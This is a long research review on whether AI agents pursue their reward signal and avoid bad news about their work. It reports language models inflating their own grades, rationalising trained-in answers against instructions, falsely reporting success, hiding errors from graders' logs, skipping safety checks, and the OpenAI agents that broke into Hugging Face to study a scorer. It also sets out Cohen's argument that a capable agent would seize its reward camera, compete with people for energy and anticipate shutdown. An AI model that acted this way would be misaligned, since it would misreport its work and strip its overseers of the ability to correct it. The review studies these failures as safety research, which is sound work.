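The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the higher value, and her confidence is the difference between the two values. In Rigoli's example, accepting that the climate is changing is worth 10 to someone if it is true and 2 if it is false. She unconsciously gives it a probability of only 0.2, so accepting it is worth 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax is worth 2, she believes in climate change with a confidence of 1.6, although her evidence points the other way. The head of an oil company, who would lose a lot of business by wrongly accepting climate change, might reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

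Rigoli argues that the model is broadly consistent with findings on confirmation bias and the "backfire effect", in which evidence against a belief strengthens it. But the model's two stages take the observation as given. If the agent could also choose its observations by the same values, free evidence could never make it worse off on average. This follows from Good's theorem, which would apply because those values depend only on the accepted belief and the truth.

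For example, suppose that believing itself sound is worth 10 to the robot if true and 4 if false, and believing itself faulty is worth 6 if true and 3 if false. The robot will believe itself sound whenever the probability that it is sound exceeds about 0.22. The imprecise gauge can move that probability only to 0.9 or 0.4, both above the threshold, so it can't change the robot's belief, and the robot has no reason to read it or avoid it. The exact gauge could change the robot's belief, and reading it is worth 0.4. Rigoli's basic model therefore predicts indifference to weak evidence and some interest in conclusive evidence. To predict that people avoid conclusive evidence, the model would need an added penalty for hearing the news.

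The two models also make different predictions about someone whose incentives change. In Rigoli's model, the agent retains the accurate probability, so an oil executive who retires could come to accept climate change without learning anything new. In Hyland and Albarracin's, the wish has altered the only belief the agent has, so the retired executive would keep that belief unless new evidence changed it.

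## Language models that judge their own work

Developers often ask a language model to assess its own answers, and some use the assessments in training. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own responses, and developers turn the criticism into training data. If the assessment also set the reward, the model could earn more reward by rating its answers more highly, even if the answers were no better. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) worked out what such a model should do, then trained two models to see how they behaved.

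### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting distinguish two kinds of action. A task action can change what the agent observes only by changing the state, as mopping the floor changes the camera image. A wireheading action changes the observation directly. The implemented reward depends on the observation and lies between 0 and 1. They make three assumptions:

- The wireheading action always has an expected reward of 1.
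- No task action has an expected reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1.
- The wireheading action is available in every state.

They then prove that the wireheading action is worth more than any task action, whatever weight γ (below 1) the agent puts on the future. An agent that always wireheads earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more. An agent that takes one task action and does as well as possible afterwards earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

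$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - r_{\text{task}} = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

The robot that earns 9.2 out of 10 by reading its gauge would lose at least 0.08 on this scale with each honest job. Patience makes no difference, because γ drops out, but it does so only because wireheading never harms the agent's prospects. If someone might notice and take the shortcut away, the third assumption would fail, and a patient agent could do better by working. The assumptions also remove the uncertainty in Ring and Orseau's setup about whether the agent has a delusion box.

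Africa and Ting apply this to a language model by treating its action as a pair, an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1, and setting the reward equal to g. A grade of 1 then earns more than any lower grade. The lemma predicts inflated grades but not bad answers, since an excellent answer with a grade of 1 earns as much as nonsense with a grade of 1. If the answers also get worse, it is because the reward doesn't depend on their quality.

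The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models. They had three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Each task had three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
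|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Training lasted 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples five times. The method, REINFORCE, resembles the actor-critic update but replaces the critic with a running average of past rewards. When a reward exceeded that average, the update made both the answer and its grade more likely.

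The clearest result came from Llama on summarisation. When Llama's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, both reward and accuracy were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summaries when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade was ignored. They attribute the extra 0.37 to the model's control over its reward, because the prompts were the same in both conditions.

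The effects were smaller on the clearer tasks. Grade inflation on film reviews was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and near zero or negative on reviews and arithmetic when the grade was ignored. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can learn to overgrade itself while still doing the task.

### How much the inflation shows

Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because a model with a low expected score gains more from a guaranteed 1. But inflation may be lower on easy tasks simply because there is less room for it. No grade can exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. Mistral's inflation on arithmetic could be at most 0.25, even if it gave itself full marks every time.

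ROUGE makes the summarisation figures hard to interpret as well. A good one-sentence summary can score low because it uses different words from the reference or leaves out some details. A model that gives such a summary 0.75 may be using a more sensible scale than ROUGE, and part of the 0.55 could come from this mismatch instead of overconfidence.

The comparison between conditions is safer, because both used ROUGE. But the 0.37 of extra "inflation" combines higher grades with lower accuracy. If accuracy in the honest condition was about 0.20, as in the control, the average grade there was about 0.75, compared with about 0.97 when the grade was the reward. Grades would then have risen by about 0.22 and accuracy fallen by about 0.15. A good part of the extra "inflation" would therefore come from worse summaries, as expected once the reward stops depending on them.

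The name of the honest condition is also a little misleading. The model received the same reward whatever grade it gave itself, so training did not reward honesty. The condition shows what happens to self-grades when there is no incentive to inflate them, but it doesn't test the effect of an incentive to grade accurately.

The experimenters put in the shortcut themselves, as Majha and colleagues did with the blue tile in their simulations. A model that sometimes gives itself a high grade will find the shortcut almost immediately, and 500 rounds were enough for training to reinforce it. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist inflation or exploit it more subtly, and that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades to influence people even if the grades didn't affect its reward. They tested neither possibility, and they report no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

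The experiment also doesn't show that either model avoided bad news. The reward depended only on the grade the model wrote, so nothing else had to change. A model that writes 1 may still carry accurate information about how poor its summary is.

### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can see how a model gets from the evidence to a conclusion it has been rewarded for. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded a model for one kind of answer and then instructed it to give the opposite kind.

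Howe and Carroll trained versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, the model earned reward for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, it earned reward for consistently recommending one side of a choice, either between a safe and a risky option or between a reward now and a larger one later. The model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and they trained it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. They repeated this ten times over about 230 prompts per setting. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the score depended only on the answer, so the model could write any reasoning that led to that answer.

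For the test, the prompt included a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed the training. For example, a version trained to prefer safe options was instructed to recommend whatever offered the highest potential payoff. All the versions followed the constitution less and less as training progressed. Over the same period, their reasoning received higher ratings from a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated).

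One test question offers a choice between a garden that may contain hidden treasure or nothing and a bamboo grove that is certain to contain several useful tools. The version trained on safety chose the grove, although its constitution required it to maximise the payoff. It quoted this principle in support of its choice, writing that the highest potential reward was the certainty of finding the tools. It had reinterpreted the principle to fit the answer it had learned to give.

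Some of this was due to the prompt. In the four choice settings, it first asked the model what it wanted to do, then how each principle supported that choice, and finally how the choice "actually fulfills" any principle it seemed to violate. A model that follows these instructions will produce rationalisations even without special training. Howe and Carroll therefore tried a stricter prompt, which told the model to work through the principles and recommend what they required. The models obeyed more often, but in most settings obedience still declined over training. The prompt for harmful requests never asked for the model's own preference, yet that model also came to comply with such requests. After one round of training, it recognised a question about buying illegal drugs as harmful, but after four it argued that the question didn't directly violate the principle of harmlessness because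 it didn't promote hate or harm towards anyone in particular.

The ratings are less reliable than the change in behaviour. The rating model's instructions listed ignoring the constitution as a sign that reasoning wasn't genuine, so an increase in responses that ignored it would by itself raise the scores for motivated reasoning. The rating model also seems to have labelled some genuine reasoning as motivated. For the safety-trained version, it rated only 45 per cent of the responses as mostly genuine or better after the first round, although nearly 60 per cent followed the constitution. With an earlier prompt, it had missed about a fifth of the motivated reasoning.

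In a small share of cases, the model's reasoning led the judge to mark a wrong answer correct. In one example, the constitution favoured long-term value, and the choice was between a fine sword now and a legendary one in a year. The model chose the fine sword and wrote that it might not need the legendary one by then. The judge accepted this as a reasonable reading and marked the answer correct. When it saw such answers without the reasoning, it marked them wrong.

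These results show that reward for a conclusion can distort the reasoning that leads to it, even when the model can see the relevant instruction. This is interference at the last of the four points, where an agent uses what it has observed. The results don't show what the model would have concluded privately, or whether the idea of a private conclusion applies to a model of this kind. Training may have made certain answers more likely, along with the sort of text that usually comes before them. Howe and Carroll also trained only on examples that conflicted with the later instructions, so their results don't show what would happen if only, say, 5 per cent of the examples conflicted.

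### Unchecked reports of success

In ordinary use, a model judges its own work mainly when it reports what it has done. A *coding agent* is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a developer, and many developers read its report instead of following each step. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 such reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 per cent). One author labelled each report by comparing it with the session's record, and another checked the labels.

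Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69 per cent overstated the success of the task. In one session, the agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. When the user restarted the server, the same errors came back because the new routine discarded every instruction it was meant to run. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try. The agents had really made the edits and run the tests, but this work didn't establish what they claimed.

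Because these 339 claims all come from disputes, they may overrepresent errors that users can easily notice, such as a program that still crashes. Users are also more likely to complain about an agent that falsely claims success than about one that understates what it did.

Other studies also find that agents often claim success when they have failed, but the rates vary widely. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with what had changed in two simulated environments. In the first, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of their failures on customer-service tasks where only the agent could act, but in 3 per cent on telecom tasks where the simulated customer could act too. In the second, the rate was 76 per cent among coding agents that explicitly reported a status. The telecom rate may be lower because a customer who can try the phone can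 expose a failure before the agent claims success, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

The errors tend to make the agent's work look better than it is. *AgentSWE* (2026) had models build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. Six of the nine were about building a new agent, and in four of those the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

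Such one-sided errors could come from carelessness as well as from a motive. An agent that edits a file and forgets to rerun it will normally assume that the file works, and forgetting rarely leads anyone to report a failure that didn't happen.

### Avoidance, carelessness and false reports

An unchecked claim of success can have at least three explanations, which would show up differently in an experiment:

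| Explanation | What the agent does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of bad news | Knows of a check and leaves it because the result may be bad | It checks less when finding a failure counts against it, even if checking is free |
| Carelessness or lack of skill | Doesn't think of the check, or runs one that misses the error | It neglects good news too, and corrects errors once someone points them out |
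| False reporting | Sees the failure and reports success | The failure appears in its own record |

Some cases clearly belong in the last row. In *AgentSWE*, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded that its delivered version had become worse on four tasks, then left all four out of its report.

The best evidence for lack of skill comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). They gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of real software projects and graded each request with hidden tests. The agents did look for errors by writing and running tests, and they submitted the work once those tests passed. But passing their own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. After a mistake, the next request started from the faulty code and failed about twice as often as it would have from sound code.

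Cuadron and Gupta also asked each model to review finished code without saying who had written it. The models judged correctly 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Seven of the ten models accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. The models had no stake in the anonymous code, so a reluctance to find fault with their own work can't explain these errors.

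The agents also used bad news when they got it. After a single message that verification had failed, they repaired 28 to 60 per cent of the newly failing tests, compared with 8 to 30 per cent without the message. The share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 per cent. Starting afresh without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from the message. These results don't rule out avoidance, because an agent could also protect itself by writing tests it is likely to pass. But avoidance isn't needed to explain why agents miss an error that they can't recognise even when asked to examine it.

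Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for the reports that Yang and colleagues examined. They built a detector from a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and gave it each report with the record of the work that preceded it. The detector found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, while the same model found 60 per cent when simply asked to look for them, so most of the evidence was in the agents' own records. Checking whether a record supports a claim is easier than checking whether code is correct, yet the agents often seem not to have done it.

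One case looks a lot like avoidance. An agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The agent saw that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside error messages, which the filter would have hidden. But programmers also filter long outputs to save space, and a single session isn't enough to tell whether the agent was doing that or avoiding bad news.

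Agents overlook information even when it isn't bad news about their work. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a command that would give the agent the complete solution to its task. Some agents discovered the command but never used it. They may have suspected a trap or preferred their own approach, but they can't have been avoiding bad news, because the command would have given them a correct answer.

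*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens on tasks that would harm someone if completed. When the fact that revealed the harm was in an email the task didn't require them to open, the agents opened it in none of the runs in one configuration and 6 per cent in another, and they nearly always went ahead with the harmful action. In eight of the nine runs where they did open the email, they stopped. Reading it would have changed what the agents did, but they had no particular reason to expect bad news there. When the fact was in a record they had to read, many still caused the harm after reading it.

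*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) is the closest test of avoidance. Four models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence about a system, such as a medical or fraud-detection tool, before launching it. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned 0. Tafveez varied the probability and severity of a problem and the penalty for looking. Overall, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96 per cent of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72, GPT-5.5 in 68 and o3 in 48.

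Not looking at the evidence is sometimes the right choice. Suppose every problem would cause a failure, and a model that finds one always cancels. If the probability of a problem is q, looking saves 150q points on average, before any deduction for looking. With a deduction of 60 points, looking is worthwhile only if q is above 0.4. The models responded strongly to the size of the deduction and to severity, but much less to probability. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, although the models' explanations relied heavily on expected value.

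In a follow-up with 50 scenarios, Tafveez tested the effect of deducting points for looking separately from the effect of what could follow from the evidence. When looking lost no points and created no obligations, all four models always looked. Deducting 60 points reduced this to between 18 and 72 per cent. When looking lost no points but the model had to fix any problem it found, and the project might be delayed or cancelled, GPT-5.5 and Opus still always looked, Sonnet looked 90 per cent of the time, and o3 only 40. Without the threat of cancellation, o3 looked 86 per cent of the time, so most of its avoidance was a response to what might happen to the project.

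Tafveez concludes that costs and payoffs explain why models skipped the evidence better than a preference not to know does, with o3 as a partial exception. That seems right for these scenarios, but the evidence was about someone else's system, not the model's own work. The prompt also stated the option to look, whereas a coding agent has to think of running a test. No model that skipped the evidence gave strategic ignorance as its reason, but this is weak evidence because the labelling rules favoured expected-value reasoning and a model's explanation can omit what influenced its choice.

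None of these experiments isolates avoidance of bad news about the agent's own work, and it isn't clear that any existing experiment does. To isolate it, an experiment could offer an agent a free and accurate check of work it had just finished. In one condition, failures would count against the agent only if it found them, and in the other they would count either way. An agent that skipped the check only in the first condition would be avoiding bad news because finding it would count against the agent, while one that skipped the check equally often in both would more likely be careless.

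### Graders who see only part of the work

The grader can also miss bad news that the agent knows about. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The standard theory assumes that the people whose comparisons determine the reward see everything that happened, but Lang and colleagues assume that they see only some of it and fill in the rest from their beliefs.

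The main example is an assistant that installs software. The grader reads a log, and the assistant can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of it. If the log has no entry for a program, the grader can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden one is worth −6 because the user has to discover it, and skipping is worth 0. A grader that assigns probability p to a hidden failure when the entry is missing will value the outcome at −6p. Leaving successful installations aside, hiding a failure gets a better grade than showing it unless p is above about 0.83, even though hiding it is always worse for the user.

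Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent gets a better evaluation by making the grader overestimate its performance. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did well. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Graders encourage inflation when they are trusting and overjustification when they are distrustful.

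They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the grader's limited view leads training to the wrong policy. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its value as the grader estimates it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the grader overestimates the policy's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which the grader underestimates them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}.$$

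If no policy both looks best and is best, the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that is best. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. The policy shows deceptive inflation if the grader overestimates it more (higher E⁺), and overjustification if the agent gets worse results in order to be underestimated less (lower E⁻).

The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that training has unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that the grader judges each case without knowing the agent's policy. A perfectly rational grader who knew the policy would expect the tricks and discount them, and the gap between J_obs and J would disappear. Real graders fall between these two cases and may become more suspicious as they learn what agents do.

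If the designers know what the grader can see and what it believes, they can account for this when they infer the reward. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues found the best policy this way in three of four cases where the standard method had failed. In the fourth, different reward functions fitted the grader's choices equally well, and more feedback of the same kind could not have shown which was right.

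Language models that act as graders have some of the same weaknesses. Advani tested how well five of them detected false success, using five ways of prompting. On the customer-service tasks, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because they relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. Yang and colleagues describe a related effect in training. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON began adding statements that its answers were helpful or perfect, so its developers wrote a principle against judging its own performance. Some judges are harder to fool. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a fixed persuasive response without any task information won less than 1 per cent of comparisons.

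A grader's limited view can also affect whether an agent looks for its own mistakes. Suppose the grader reads everything the agent has read and takes off points for each failure in the log. This works like the penalty c for bad readings on the fault gauge, and if the penalty is large enough, the agent does better by not running the test. If the agent could delete the failure from the log afterwards, it would not have this reason to skip the test, because it could use the result without the grader seeing it. So an agent that can't hide the failures it finds has a stronger incentive not to look for them, unless it loses just as many points for failures it doesn't find.

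## Whether trained agents pursue their reward signal

The models that graded their own answers could control their reward by writing a single number. Most agents would have to do much more, such as find and take control of the sensor, program or person that produces the reward. An agent is unlikely to do this by accident, so the danger of full wireheading depends largely on whether training makes capable agents want the reward itself. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they are considering different kinds of agent.

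### The number on the box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently capable agent would interfere with its reward even if its designers had specified the reward perfectly. They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience what its actions do and where the number comes from.

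Two explanations fit everything it has seen. On the *distal* model, its reward is the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, its reward is the number the camera sees. These correspond to the intended and the implemented reward. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict the same rewards, so the data leave their relative probability where it started:

$$\frac{P(\text{distal}\mid \text{data})}{P(\text{proximal}\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})}$$

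The agent could test the two models by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent would receive 1, which would refute the distal model. No experiment could refute the proximal model in the same way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that the agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to.

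Whether the experiment is worth trying depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by honest work, has N steps left, and gives the proximal model a probability q. Trying the paper takes one step, which earns 1 if the proximal model is right and, at worst, nothing if it is wrong. If the paper works and nobody removes it, the agent earns 1 at every later step too. The attempt then pays if

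$$q > \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4N}.$$

With five steps left, q has to exceed 23 per cent. With a thousand steps left, 0.15 per cent is enough.

After a successful test, the agent would try to keep the camera reading a 1. Cohen and colleagues explain in The Decoder that more energy can always reduce the risk of damage to the camera from threats such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interviewer suggests that the agent could more easily edit its own memory. Cohen answers that this wouldn't be enough, because the agent would expect someone to shut it down the next day.

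The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates this assumption, but he doubts that ordinary progress would produce one by chance.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model. A chess program probably would have one, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a story about a planet, a computer and a memory cell.
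- It can test the two models cheaply.
- If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The last two concern what the agent can do, while the dispute about what goals it would have is mostly about the first and third. Cohen defends the third by arguing that an agent doing useful work in the real world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

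One of Cohen's interviewers proposed holding up paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. He replied that the agent could adopt a longer proximal model, in which its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like someone to investigate that.

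### What reinforcement leaves behind

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, doubts that training produces an agent of this kind. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), he argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it without necessarily making the agent pursue reward. He mainly has in mind methods that adjust a policy directly, like the actor's update rule. In that rule, the reward determines how the numbers in the policy change, but the resulting policy need not represent reward or aim for it.

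In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but it can predict that this would make it care about buttons and that less rubbish would then reach the bin, so its current goals give it a reason not to.

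Turner compares this with people and drugs. Some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest reward if the agent tries everything often enough. A person who learned that way would end up addicted to whichever drug was most rewarding. Real agents don't explore so thoroughly, and many people who know what cocaine does choose never to try it.

He also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people care about that above all else. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

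The argument is weaker for an agent that presses the button by chance before it can foresee the consequences. Turner accepts that the reward would then make the agent more likely to press it, and he advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the agent understands it. Nothing kept the agents in the tomato garden away from the bucket, so they came across it while exploring, and training then reinforced using it.

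### Reward as evidence and reward as a goal

Cohen's main reply, which he also gives in Hear This Idea, uses an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend its first attempts at each game finding out what raises the score. It therefore has to treat some observation as evidence about what it should do. A physical device delivers that observation, so the agent can interfere with the device. Cohen doesn't mind whether anyone calls the observation "reward". He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any person in many kinds of settings without trying to.

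Critics answered that an agent can learn from a score without making the score its goal. For example, a monk may correctly predict that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because he knows it would change what he cares about. Similarly, someone who enjoys winning games uses the score to learn the rules but may have no interest in hacking the console to get a high score.

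The disagreement seems to be about what kind of agent training produces. The agent in Cohen's magic-box argument is unsure what its goal is and treats reward as evidence about it. Turner's robot already has goals, so it has nothing to learn by covering the camera. Training alone can't settle which kind of agent will emerge. If an agent never gets a chance to tamper during training, a policy of winning the game and a policy of making the display show a high score earn the same reward. Cohen's point about the agent's evidence therefore applies to its designers too, since they can't tell from a good training record which policy the agent learned.

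The type of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. Turner agrees that AIXI, the idealised agent behind the delusion-box arguments, would pursue its reward because it is defined to, but he denies that this reveals much about trained networks.

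The comparison with evolution is also open to question. Cohen points out that evolution is slow and selects only on lives that creatures have lived. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a good model of the world can test a policy in simulated situations and remove weaknesses before they matter. This makes future training more likely to produce agents that track reward closely, but only if designers include simulated chances to tamper with the reward and count the forged reward as a success.

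### Wanting what comes before reward

Steven Byrnes takes an intermediate position in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which Turner credits with spotting part of the mistake earlier. Byrnes considers an agent that learns a model of the world and how good each thing in it is, then plans accordingly. The agent can't look up its reward function, so it has to learn from the rewards it happens to receive. When a reward is larger than expected, the learning algorithm gives credit to whatever the agent has in mind at the time. The agent therefore comes to want things that tend to precede reward, such as food or a friend's company.

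The reward signal itself can be among those things. Byrnes distinguishes a *weak* wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a *strong* one, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks nearly everyone has something like the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one, and he expects the same of artificial agents. Three factors affect how much the agent will want the signal:

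- **Timing.** If credit goes mainly to what happened slightly before the unexpected reward, the signal itself comes too late to receive much.
- **Order of learning.** A child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and only years later that candy causes certain signals in the brain. By then the candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to make the signals attractive. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".
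- **Type of concept.** The algorithm may favour simple functions of what the agent senses over abstract ideas, and "my reward signal" is fairly abstract.

The order in which an agent learns concepts can greatly affect the value it gives each one. Suppose candy brings a reward of 1, and the agent predicts reward by adding up the values of the concepts it has in mind. If it at first knows only about candy, the value of candy rises to 1. The prediction error is then 1 − 1 = 0, so a concept the agent learns later gains no value. If the agent instead had both concepts in mind from the first piece of candy, and they shared the credit equally, each would end up with a value of 0.5.

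Language models may be closer to the second case. They are trained on text about reward, and about machines that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner argued in 2022 that an agent wouldn't have thoughts about reward early enough for training to strengthen them. By 2025, he had accepted that this argument doesn't hold for language models. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did before, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

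In Byrnes's view, an agent may still interfere with its reward. If a robot earns reward whenever someone presses a red button, it will probably come to want the button pressed, and may seize it. But it won't necessarily want to short-circuit the wire behind the button. It would judge that plan by its present values, and the plan would destroy the thing it likes best and stop it from caring about that thing. If it did try the wire, the reward would change its values and it would want to do so again.

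A critic found this too delicate, because a slightly stupider agent would be satisfied with a video of someone pressing the button, and a slightly cleverer one might realise that the wire is what matters. Byrnes replied that with continued learning the agent would stop valuing videos, because no reward follows them. He is right about that, but continued learning would not stop the agent from valuing shorting the wire, because reward does follow when it does so.

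The critic also suspected that people resist wireheading because evolution gave them some of their concerns directly, and Cohen makes a similar objection to Turner's use of human examples. Byrnes thinks evolution shaped many of these concerns through reward, for instance by making heights frightening and leaving each person to learn how to avoid cliffs. If he is right, designers might be able to shape an agent's concerns in a similar way, but he doesn't claim to know a reward function that would make a very capable agent safe.

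### Evidence from trained models

A decisive experiment would make an agent choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. Turner has said he would change his mind if a system chose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the signal itself. The system would have to learn this from ordinary training, without being told to maximise reward or shown how.

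Turner cites Anthropic's "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024) as evidence for his view. The researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that could be exploited in increasingly serious ways, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote that code in far less than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong drive for reward in those models, but they are now several generations old. It is also weak evidence about models that have already gained reward from such a rewrite. Turner and Byrnes both expect those models to be more likely to try it again.

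Models exploit badly specified tasks far more often, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of making it work. Turner regards this as specification gaming, because the model still produces a kind of solution and leaves the reward mechanism alone. The near-perfect grades that Llama learned to give its own summaries aren't evidence of a desire for reward either. Training made high grades more common, and would have done so whether or not the model understood their purpose.

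A model's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of whether reward is its goal. A statement that some step will bring more reward may mean only that the step will work well, or may repeat text about AI systems from the model's training data. The model may also pursue reward as a means to something else. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope has pointed out that an agent with different goals might still seek control of the reward button to stop anyone from using it to change those goals.

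According to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. An agent might act this way because it wanted a high score for its own sake, or because it had learned to get past any check standing between it and a finished task. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they never had to choose between solving the task and getting the score. Some also took part in experiments that risked their own result to help the others, which would be odd for agents that cared only about their own reward. An evaluation's score may also differ from the reward used in training.

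The finding does support part of Cohen's first assumption, because these agents formed hypotheses about where their score came from and went to great lengths to test them. It also shows that an agent concerned with its score can actively seek information, at least about how it is scored.

### Looking away without wanting reward

Like the overconfident robot, an agent can learn to avoid bad news about itself without wanting reward or even having a concept of it. Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever led to it, predicts such habits.

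Foresight also protects an agent less well against information avoidance than against wireheading. An agent can reject a conspicuous plan like short-circuiting a wire because it foresees the effect on its goals, but it may leave a gauge unread without ever considering this as a plan. People's attention can stay involuntarily on an alarming subject, however unpleasant, but an artificial agent will have something similar only if its design or training provides it.

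This shows that such habits can form, but not that they last. The overconfident robot earns 1.2 more per job when it reads its gauge. Training therefore eventually restores the habit of reading it, provided the robot experiences the failed jobs, connects them with not having read the gauge, and still reads it occasionally. With accurate estimates and a learning rate of 0.1, a robot that has come to read its gauge on one job in ten needs about 110 jobs, on average, to get back to reading it on half of them. A robot that reads it on one job in a hundred needs about 900.

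Training may end before then. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes learning from feedback, which changes an agent's aims, from choosing actions to achieve them. People do both throughout their lives, but an agent whose training ends only chooses actions afterwards. If training stopped after 500 jobs, the robot that had been looking at one job in ten would have recovered. The other would still look at only about one in forty, and later failures would not change that.

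Byrnes's point about well-predicted rewards explains why even continued failures may not help. Once the robot expects 8 from an unchecked job and earns 8 on average, its failures and successes cancel out and it learns nothing new. It can find out that 9.2 was available only by reading the gauge.

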